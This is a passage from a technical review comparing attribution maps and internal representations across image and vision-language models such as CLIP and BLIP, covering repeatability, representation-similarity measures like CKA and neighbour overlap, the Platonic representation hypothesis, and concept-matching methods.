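With XRAI, maps from different architectures fall 0.51 short of perfect similarity for collapsed lungs, while maps from two copies of the same architecture fall 0.36 short. For pneumonia, the shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.16. So roughly two thirds of the apparent difference between architectures also appears when the architecture stays the same. This is a rough calculation from one pair of copies per disease, but it shows how easily someone comparing just one model of each architecture can mistake chance differences for effects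 of the architecture.

However, high repeatability isn't enough to make a method good. XRAI assigns its values to whole regions of an image, and its maps stayed fairly similar even after Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random numbers. Some of the agreement between the two copies may therefore come from the X-ray itself. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test, but its maps were less repeatable than XRAI's.

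The location of the peaks also varies between training runs. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, five runs differed only in their initial weights, but how much the maps' peaks overlapped with the regions experts had marked on chest X-rays varied substantially.

Results for a whole dataset can vary less between random starts than individual maps do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides medical images into a grid, ranks the regions by their attribution, and correlates the rankings of different models. For ResNet50 and InceptionV3, these correlations changed little from one random start to another. The method suits images with a standard layout, such as chest X-rays, where a grid cell shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. In ordinary photographs a fish may be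 anywhere, so researchers would first have to match up its parts across images.

### A different normalisation layer

Jiang and colleagues, who ran the cross-tests on image classifiers, also retrained two of their networks with individual components replaced. They wanted to know why ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T tolerate missing patches so much better than older convolutional networks. Their measure starts from the minimal sufficient groups of patches they had found in each photograph. A program removes one patch at a time from a group and counts the smaller combinations, called sub-explanations, that still keep at least half of the network's confidence.

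Suppose three patches of a bird, showing its beak, wing and tail, form such a group. If any two patches keep at least half of the confidence but no single patch does, the count is three. If every pair falls below half, the count is zero. A high count means that confidence declines gradually as patches are removed, and a low count means that it collapses. The count does not indicate which patches form the group.

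The team first reduced the area from which each layer gathers information, by giving ConvNeXt a smaller filter and Swin a smaller attention window. They then changed the normalisation, a step that keeps the values inside a network within a steady range. For a value $x$ it computes

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

before applying a learned scale and shift. In layer normalisation, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from all the channels of one input. In batch normalisation, they come from a single channel across many training images. Group normalisation uses groups of channels within one input. The table gives the average number of sub-explanations per photograph.

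| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller area, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

With the smaller area held fixed, batch normalisation cut the count by 78 percent in both networks. All eight versions classified between 80.6 and 82.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so accuracy barely reflected the change. The two small-filter ConvNeXts, one with layer normalisation and one with batch normalisation, had the same average number of sufficient groups (9.31) and nearly the same group size (6.56 and 6.50 patches), but they differed in how losing part of a group affected them.

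Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the answer, because it doesn't balance channels against one another. They found more dominant top channels in the batch-normalised networks, which supports the idea, but they didn't test it by suppressing those channels.

The size of the effect depends on how the experiment hides patches. For the counts above, a blurred copy of the image replaced the missing parts. With a plain canvas, the original ConvNeXt's count fell from 5,360 to 769 and Swin's from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet-50's only fell from 297 to 234. The team didn't report this check for the batch-normalised versions. The averages also weight photographs with large groups heavily, since a group of six patches has 62 smaller combinations and a group of twelve has 4,094. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect, because three Swin-T networks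 with different random starts averaged 6,349 sub-explanations, with a standard deviation of 488.

In cross-testing, the batch-normalised networks stayed in the same clusters as related networks. Changing the normalisation can therefore alter how a network combines evidence while it still relies on much the same parts of the image as similar networks. Normalisation can't explain the tench example, because the vision transformers in CLIP and BLIP both use layer normalisation.

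### Two encoders and two decoders

A larger change is to replace half of the model. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, built four captioning models by pairing each of two image encoders with each of two text decoders. The encoders were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. One decoder was an LSTM, an older design that produces a caption word by word while updating a running summary, and the other was a transformer. All four models learned from the same roughly 414,000 image-caption pairs with the same settings and divided the image into 196 places.

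The team recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. In the Describe task, 22 people described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The models performed both tasks, after extra training on captions for the Social task. The researchers took the weights each decoder used to mix information from the image, averaged them over the words of the caption, and computed their rank correlation with each person's gaze. They expressed the result as a percentage of the average correlation between two people's gaze, which was only 0.25 to 0.27.

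| Encoder and decoder | Social | Describe | Describe, centre preference removed | Similarity between a model's maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81% | 83% | 63% | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 74% | 60% | 48% | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 57% | 47% | 36% | 0.35 |

The choice of decoder explained 43 percent of the variance in agreement with gaze ($\eta^2=0.43$) and the choice of encoder 9 percent. Here $\eta^2$ is the part of the total squared variation that goes with one factor:

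$$\eta^2=\frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

The decoder also affected how much the maps changed between tasks. People's average gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66. The LSTM models' maps changed less than people's did, and the transformer models' maps changed much more.

Much of the LSTM models' advantage comes from the middle of the picture, where people tend to look. A map of where people looked in the other photographs reached 94 percent in the Describe task, more than any of the four models. After the team statistically removed this preference for the middle, the gap between the two decoders on the convolutional encoder shrank from 29 points to 6 and was no longer significant. With the LSTM decoder, the vision transformer then did better than the convolutional encoder, reversing the original order. The LSTM maps were also almost flat, with some weight on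 nearly all 196 places. They could still score well because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. An LSTM decoder produces one attention map, but a transformer decoder has 32 attention heads, and Christian and colleagues used the head that best matched people's gaze. This favours the transformers, so it can't explain their lower scores. But it makes the between-task figures harder to interpret, since 0.34 describes one selected head and 0.75 describes all of an LSTM's attention. The transformer decoders also have more layers and parameters, so size may account for some of the decoder's effect.

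Two models that match people's gaze equally well may also differ from each other. If two maps each have a correlation of about 0.23 with the same gaze map, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from about −0.89 to 1. In the study, Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, matched people's gaze about as well as the best of the four small models, but the correlation between the two models' maps was only 0.50.

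Even the finding that the decoder matters most depends on the measure used. When the team used the same maps to predict brain activity in eight other people, the encoder made a clear difference, but the decoder made none on average. All of these maps consist of attention weights, so the study shows that architecture changes where a decoder attends, which may differ from what its captions depend on. For BLIP, the result is most relevant to the captioning and matching layers, which aren't used to compute its cosine score.

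### Captions instead of labels

Kibria and Lafond (2026) ran the experiment that most closely matches the difference in objectives between CLIP and BLIP. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, they took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs of 200 bird species. One version learned to name the species, while the other learned to give a language model the information it needed to write captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak". Both then went through the same final training to classify the species, and reached 85.7 and 84.7 percent accuracy, respectively.

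The researchers drew maps from the attention weights of all layers, with and without weighting by gradients. They computed the share of each map that lay on the background, and the emphasis on 15 marked body parts, such as the beak and wings:

$$R_{\text{parts}}=\frac{\text{average map value near the marked parts}}{\text{average map value on the rest of the bird}}$$

| Measure | Species labels first | Captions first |
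|---|---|---|
| Background share, with gradients | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Background share, attention only | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| Emphasis on parts, with gradients | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Emphasis on parts, attention only | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Confidence as the highest-valued patches disappear first | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Confidence as the lowest-valued patches disappear first | 0.772 | 0.705 |

The last two rows give areas under the curve for the maps with gradients. Training on captions evidently changed the maps in a way that lasted through five further rounds of identical training. The shift from background to bird appeared with both kinds of map and three random starts. A similar shift appeared on photographs of cats and dogs, where the background share fell from 52.8 to 47.9 percent for the maps with gradients. With a larger vision transformer, the shift nearly disappeared for the attention-only maps (68.7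 against 68.0 percent).

The captions may be responsible for some of this, since the bird captions describe visible parts and leave out the surroundings. But the cat and dog captions did describe the scene, and the background share still fell. Changing from labels to captions changes both the information in the training data and the objective, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

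Kibria and Lafond interpret the faster loss of confidence in the fifth row as a sign that the caption-trained model's maps are more faithful. But that model also lost more confidence when the least important patches were removed (sixth row), so a simpler explanation may be that it is just less confident about damaged images in general. Subtracting the fifth row from the sixth gives 0.595 for the label-trained model and 0.572 for the caption-trained one, a slight advantage for the label-trained model.

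The bird experiment compared a model trained to write captions with one trained to name species. Neither received contrastive training, so the experiment doesn't show how learning to write captions would change the maps of a model like CLIP. It therefore doesn't establish that BLIP's map of the tench emphasised a part of the fish because BLIP, unlike CLIP, learned to write captions.

### Contrastive objectives and their data

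Other researchers have compared captioning with contrastive training, but they measured task performance. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) trained vision transformers of matching sizes with the two objectives and compared their classification, captioning, question answering and sensitivity to word order. In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026), captioning did better than contrastive training on most chest X-ray tasks when the objective applied to the whole image. These scores don't show whether the objectives lead a model to rely on different regions of an image.

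*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It adds two training objectives that tie noun phrases in a caption to the image, and compares the resulting attention with SigLIP's. For the caption "black sweater", a sign in the background received less attention than it did with SigLIP, while most of the patches on the sweater received at least as much. Attention changed similarly in a second picture, for a tablecloth. The method was designed to have this effect, and two pictures don't establish how often it occurs.

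Training data alone can change which cues CLIP uses. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports on CLIP models trained with the same settings on different selections of web data. Some selections had many captions that repeated words printed in the image, and others had no images with printed text. Models trained on many of these captions became good at matching pictures of words to the same words in a caption, but the model trained without printed text did best on the ordinary tasks. Two such models could therefore depend on different parts of a photograph that includes a shop sign, even though their architecture and objective are identical.

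Moeller and colleagues' comparison of CLIP models covers more photographs, but the models came from separate training runs that differed in more than the data. The fine-tuning results help a little, because two of these models received the same additional data. On COCO, the gap between OpenAI's model and the LAION model in the median share of attribution inside the named object's box narrowed from 22.9 to 6.9 percentage points after fine-tuning. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, it narrowed only from 26.2 to 18.8 points. Fine-tuning on the same data can thus bring two models closer on this measure, but their earlier training may still matter.

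No published experiment appears to have changed only the objective, or only the data, between a CLIP-like and a BLIP-like model and then compared their attribution maps. So the difference over the tench could come from BLIP's captioning and matching losses, its cleaner captions, the random starting weights, or some combination of these.

Researchers could test the objective with less compute than retraining both models from the beginning by continuing to train several copies of one released CLIP model on the same image-caption pairs. Half the copies would use the contrastive loss alone, and the other half would add a captioning loss. Each copy would receive the data in a different order. If maps of the cosine score differed more between the two groups than within them, the captioning loss would be the cause.

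## Comparing the models' internal representations

Researchers can use attribution maps to compare two models on one photograph at a time. They can also run both models on thousands of photographs and check whether photographs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Even if they do, the models' attribution maps may differ, because a map also depends on how a model uses its vectors. But if CLIP and BLIP organised photographs very differently, it would not be surprising for their maps of the tench photograph to differ.

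### Encodings with different coordinates

Since CLIP and BLIP have different axes, researchers compare relations between photographs, not the vectors themselves. For $n$ photographs, they subtract a model's average vector from each of its vectors and build an $n \times n$ table $K$, where $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the resulting vectors for photographs $i$ and $j$. Rotating all of the model's vectors does not change this table.

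Centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats the tables of models $A$ and $B$ as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and asks only which photographs are closest. If $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ photographs most similar to photograph $i$ in model $A$, then

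$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

Two unrelated models would have an overlap of $k/(n-1)$ on average.

In the invented example below, each model encodes a photograph as a single number. CKA is then simply the squared correlation between two columns.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench in water | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Tench in a hand | −11 | −11 | −9 |
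| Pike in water | −9 | 8 | −11 |
| Pike in a hand | −8 | 9 | −8 |
| Beagle on grass | 8 | −9 | 8 |
| Beagle on snow | 9 | −8 | 11 |
| Wolf on grass | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Wolf on snow | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| CKA with model A | 1 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Overlap with model A, $k=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap with model A, $k=3$ | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Model B keeps each species together but places the beagles near the tench and the pike near the wolves. Like model A, model C separates fish from the other animals, but within each group it pairs photographs with the same surroundings. CKA depends mostly on the large distances, so it is nearly as high for A and C as it would be for identical models. Overlap with one neighbour depends on the smallest distances, so it is low for A and C. Overlap with three neighbours is high, because each photograph's three nearest neighbours in both models are the rest of its group.

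A high CKA can also have little to do with what a model has learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained networks with random weights had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). CKA varied even more by layer, averaging 0.875 before the point where a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly and 0.274 after it. The study covered only language models, but a CKA comparison of CLIP and BLIP would also need to be checked against untrained networks and across layers.

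### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same world behind them. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. First, the more tasks a representation must solve, the fewer representations will work. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to form the best one. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further.

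The first test compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, measuring how much each photograph's nearest neighbours overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks gave the photographs similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from one another.

In the second test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how much each item's nearest neighbours overlapped between the two kinds of model. A language model's overlap with the vision models rose roughly in line with how well it predicted text. CLIP's image encoders overlapped more with language models than the other vision models did, but this overlap fell after the encoders were fine-tuned on ImageNet classification.

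If the hypothesis is right, CLIP and BLIP should already have fairly similar encodings, and their stronger successors should have more similar ones. Huh and colleagues note that a model of touch and a model of sight might never fully converge, because touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. This limit doesn't apply to the image encoders of CLIP and BLIP, which receive the same photograph.

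### A test with millions of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very close. A photograph of a car may have another car as its neighbour in both models because the set contains few cars. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 original images and captions as queries and adding up to 15 million candidate neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When they instead kept $k$ at one percent of the set, the overlap hardly changed. So the two models agree on broad categories but largely disagree on which items within a category are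 most alike. With a million candidates and $k=10$, stronger language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2 than weaker ones did.

The comparison most relevant to CLIP and BLIP was only a control, in which pairs of models with the same kind of input, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged sets. Two image models with quite different training can therefore share a good part of their fine structure. CLIP and BLIP both learned from captioned images, whereas DINOv2 learned from images alone, so CLIP and BLIP may well overlap at least as much, though this is a guess based on their training rather than a measurement.

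Koepke and colleagues then looked for the shared structure in ImageNet photographs, for which they had detailed captions written. They used CKA and a second measure, the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Vision–language pairs scored 83 to 92 percent as high as pairs of vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent as high on the rank correlation. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the team kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Longer captions helped at first, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

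They also repeated the original experiment with 55 language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend among the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than assuming that each newer model had the newer models' average overlap. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

### Chance agreement in large models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raised a different problem: CKA can rise with model size even when nothing is shared. Suppose a researcher shuffles the captions so that none belongs to its image. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected CKA in that case as

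$$\mathbb E[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective numbers of directions in which each model's vectors vary. With 1,024 pairs and 100 directions in both models, shuffled captions give a CKA of about 0.10. With 500 directions, they give 0.49. Neighbour overlap has no such problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

Depth adds to the effect because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 chances of a high score, and doubling the number of layers in both gives 1,152.

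Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeating the entire calculation with shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers. If $c$ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. They applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the original 1,024 images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall arrangement would also have the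 same neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one percent of the set, and at that level they had found only broad categories in common.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, question the contrast between local and global, because neighbour overlap ignores distances and CKA doesn't. For a global measure without distances, they link all the items by the shortest possible network, a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that two models share. To bring distances back in gradually, they give each shared link or neighbour a weight

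$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. If one length is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 at $\tau=1$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.01$. Without the weights, agreement generally rose with model size for both neighbours and trees. With stricter weights it fell, and the rise with size flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items belong together, near and far, but much less on how far apart they are.

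Shi and colleagues found problems with several of these claims. About 88 percent of the tree links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the overlap at $k=1$ and measures little of the global arrangement. Gröger and colleagues' calibration can also remove or reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, although this family had only three sizes. At a fixed layer, with no search for the best pair, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four language-model families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question, which partly defends Huh and colleagues.

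Even the fixed-layer results depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing the vectors. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for one model family, the size trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

They also measured how quickly overlap at $k=10$ falls as a set of COCO photographs grows from 256 to 16,384. The exponent $b$ describes this rate, assuming overlap is proportional to $n^b$, where $n$ is the number of photographs. The last column is calculated from $b$.

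| Models compared | Typical exponent $b$ | Overlap left after the set grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 2% |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Two copies of a language model, different random starts | −0.01 | 96% |

Shi and colleagues point out that part of every fall in overlap comes from measuring at a finer scale. But the retrained copies of the language model lost almost no overlap when given captions of the same photographs, so a finer scale doesn't always reduce agreement. Vision models seem to differ in their fine structure more than chance variation in training would explain, though copies of a vision model would be a better control. CLIP and BLIP could therefore both represent a tench as a fish but place it closest to different fish.

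### Whether the objective decides how similar two models are

Huh and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet classification made it less similar to the language models, which suggests that training affects similarity. The fine-tuning changed both the data and the objective, so this result can't separate their effects.

Shi and colleagues isolated the objective mathematically. They compared CLIP's type of contrastive loss with another contrastive loss, called spectral, in an idealised model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, both learn the same order of distances, but the spectral loss compresses the large ones. A squared distance $D$ under the first becomes

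$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

under the second, where $t$ is a temperature setting. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every photograph keeps its neighbours, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the models receive. In simulations with $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs. With $2^{28}$ examples or fewer, none did.

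Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs, each made up of a pretrained vision model and a language model. Stretching one model's distances, beyond simple rescaling, explained at most about 0.1 percent of the disagreement, so the models differed in which items they placed close together. The theory covers only two contrastive losses, so it can't predict how the captioning and matching losses affect BLIP's image vectors.

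Measuring the similarity of CLIP and BLIP would require only their image encoders and a large set of photographs. Measuring overlap at several values of $k$ would show at what level of detail the encoders begin to disagree. A third encoder, trained with CLIP's loss on BLIP's captions, would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

### One dictionary for three vision models

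A similarity score doesn't identify what two models have in common. Two models might both place photographs of tench close together, one because of the fins and the other because someone is holding the fish. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to an old problem in philosophy. If a brain state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light can also cause it, correlation alone can't settle whether the state stands for dogs or for something broader. They argue that we also need to know what the rest of the system uses the state for, and that similarity scores don't measure this.

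*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* presents a method that could help name what models share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal vector as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. Its encoder picks the concepts and their strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Each of the three models has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same dictionary.

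At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a code $Z$, and uses $Z$ to rebuild the activations of every model. The loss adds up the errors:

$$Z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_j\big\lVert A^{(j)}-ZD^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

$W^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ belong to model $i$'s encoder, $D^{(j)}$ is model $j$'s decoder, and TopK sets all but the strongest entries to zero. If entry 50 stands for dog faces in SigLIP, it also has to help rebuild DINOv2's activations for the same pictures, so training pushes each entry towards having the same meaning across models.

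To separate common concepts from those of one model, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each concept became active, or "fired", in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the firings of a concept, the firing entropy for $M$ models is

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

A concept's entropy is 1 if it fires equally often for all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often for two and never for the third, and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 concepts had an entropy close to 1, and a second cluster had values around 0.6. Few had an entropy below 0.2. Some of these fired only for DINOv2, on converging lines, tilted views and the corners of box-shaped objects. SigLIP had concepts that fired for both a thing and its written name.

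An entropy of 1 means that the models use a concept equally often, but not necessarily in the same places. The team therefore also counted how often all three models fired on the same piece of an image. For the most important concepts, this happened in more than half of the cases. Averaged over each model's 1,000 most important concepts, the share was 34 percent of SigLIP's firings, 33 percent of the classifier's and 27 percent of DINOv2's. So even with a dictionary built to bring the models together, the three often did not all fire for a concept in the same place, and these differences could show up in an attribution map.

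The team found that concepts on which the models fired together more often also tended to contribute more to reconstructing the activations (a correlation of 0.63, and 0.89 among the most frequent concepts). Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a concept that fires often has more chances both to fire in the models together and to contribute to the reconstruction.

The training also favours shared concepts, since an entry that helps reconstruct the representations of three models lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single model. When the researchers trained a separate dictionary for each model, only 23 to 38 percent of the universal concepts had a close counterpart in those dictionaries. They interpret this as evidence that joint training discovers additional concepts. It could also mean that the joint dictionary describes each model less well, which probably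 makes its count of shared concepts too high.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, let each model have its own concepts and then test whether the other model contains them. Their method, RSVC, takes the images that the models assign to one class, cuts them into patches and runs each patch through both models. It splits the first model's activations into ten concepts,

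$$A_1\approx U_1W_1$$

where each column of $U_1$ records how strongly one concept is present in every patch. A linear regression then tries to predict $U_1$ from the second model's activations $A_2$, with a penalty that favours using few of its neurons. The correlation between the predicted and the real column is the similarity for that concept.

The first test of RSVC used two bird classifiers that differed in a known way. One had learned that a pink square usually marks the common eider, a species of duck. In the other's training photographs, the square appeared at random on all species, so it was useless for telling them apart. Both models classified about 34 percent of test photographs correctly. RSVC found a concept for the pink square in the first model, and that concept's similarity to the second model was about zero, while two other concepts from the first model matched the second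 well.

A concept found in only one model may have little effect on that model's answers, so Kondapaneni and colleagues added a replacement test. They replace the strengths of one concept in the first model with values predicted from the second model's activations. They then rebuild the first model's activations, pass them through its final layer and check whether its answer changes. As a baseline, they repeat the test with values predicted from the first model's own activations. If the answer changes only with the second model's values, the second model lacks information that the first one uses to reach its answer.

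They compared four pairs of image classifiers: a small and a large ResNet, a ResNet and a vision transformer, a small and a large vision transformer, and two transformers pretrained without labels by different methods (DINO and MAE). Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. In the replacement test, replacing a concept that was important to the model's decisions changed the answers more when the concept was less similar. Replacing an unimportant concept had almost no effect.

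In three of the pairs, some concepts that were important to one model had only a weak or moderate match in the other. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting weights. Predictions of this concept from the small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. Both models could answer "barbell" for a photograph of a weightlifter while only the ResNet used a concept for the hands.

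DINO and MAE had no such concepts, even though their pretraining objectives differ. The researchers had fine-tuned both models on the same bird photographs before comparing them, which may have removed earlier differences. Moeller and colleagues also found that attributions for CLIP models became more alike after the models were trained on the same captions.

A low similarity shows only that a simple linear formula can't recover the concept, so the second model may still encode it in a more complicated way. A high similarity shows that the second model contains the information, but not that it uses that information. The replacement test doesn't show whether the second model uses it either, because the test measures the effect on the first model's answer.

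### Attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, changed the insides of vision-language models directly. They studied LLaVA-1.5 and a version of BLIP that answers questions. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between the two words. The researchers run it on the goat, but copy in the output that one attention head produced for the puppy, and measure how far the answer moves towards "puppy":

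$$\text{effect}=(z'_{\text{puppy}}-z'_{\text{goat}})-(z^*_{\text{puppy}}-z^*_{\text{goat}})$$

Here $z'$ is the model's raw score for a word with the copied output, and $z^*$ is the score without it. If the scores for "puppy" and "goat" are 1 and 4 without the copied output, and 2.5 and 3 with it, the head's effect is 2.5. A second version of the test swaps words in the question instead of swapping the photograph.

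The team did this for every cross-attention head in BLIP and every self-attention head in LLaVA's language model, on questions about objects and actions, object states, and facial expressions. They call a head universal if its effect is at least two standard deviations above average in all of these tasks. A universal head therefore matters across tasks within one model, but isn't necessarily shared by BLIP and LLaVA. The study doesn't match heads between the two models.

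BLIP has three universal heads. Golovanevsky and colleagues worked out what each does by looking at its attention weights.

| BLIP head | Effect is large when researchers change | What its attention does |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | The question | Moves away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise get most of the attention |
| Layer 3, head 0 | The question or the photograph | Falls on the object named by the word |
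| Layer 5, head 3 | The photograph | Moves away from the object |

LLaVA has seven universal attention heads that matter for both photographs and questions. All of them do what BLIP's layer 0 head does, and none links a word to the object it names. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention links words to places in the image but LLaVA's self-attention doesn't.

The evidence for BLIP is fairly good because it comes from changing the model, not just observing it. The contrast with LLaVA is less certain because the team looked at attention from the answer word in BLIP but from the marker before the answer in LLaVA. LLaVA also has a dozen heads that matter only when the photograph changes. The team's account of what heads do covers only the seven, so some of the others might link words to objects.

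BLIP uses the same kind of cross-attention layers to compute its matching score, but not its cosine similarity. These layers also show that BLIP's raw attention can be misleading. A map of the head in layer 5 would leave the object dark, even though that head strongly affects the answer. Averaging it with the head in layer 3 would weaken the highlight on the object.

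## Why similar representations can give different maps

Two models can represent photographs in much the same arrangement and still produce different attribution maps. How much the maps can differ depends on how closely the models match, and part of this relationship follows from the definitions alone.

### Models that differ only by a rotation

Suppose that model B's image vectors and text vectors are both the same rotation of model A's, for every possible image and text. As the first section showed, such a rotation leaves every score unchanged. The two models' scores therefore also respond identically to a small change in any pixel $I_p$:

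$$S_B(I,T)=S_A(I,T)$$

$$\frac{\partial S_B}{\partial I_p}=\frac{\partial S_A}{\partial I_p}$$

The first line is true of every image, including one that differs from $I$ in a single pixel, so the second line follows. For the same reason, hiding a patch changes both scores by the same amount. If accurate pixel-gradient or occlusion maps differ, the models can't be rotations of each other. This rules out only the strongest form of sharing, which a single image-text pair with different scores would rule out without any map.

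Real models come fairly close to being rotations of each other. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with a copy trained on LAION's web data, with SigLIP, and with FLAVA, another image-text model. They subtracted each model's average vector, collected the vectors for the same photographs as the columns of $X$ and $\tilde X$, and looked for the rotation (reflections allowed) that best turns one set into the other:

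$$\hat Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=1}\lVert\tilde X-QX\rVert^2$$

On photographs of pets, rotation raised the average cosine between one model's vector and the other's from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation $\hat Q$, fitted only to images, also brought the text vectors much closer together. General linear maps and small neural networks matched the image vectors better but worked poorly on text. The experiments did not include BLIP.

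Representations with a cosine of 0.85 can still give quite different maps. Two vectors of length one with that cosine are 0.55 apart, so their scores with a caption could differ by up to 0.55. The true mismatch may be larger, because the researchers added the second model's average vector back before computing the cosine, and this probably raised the cosine.

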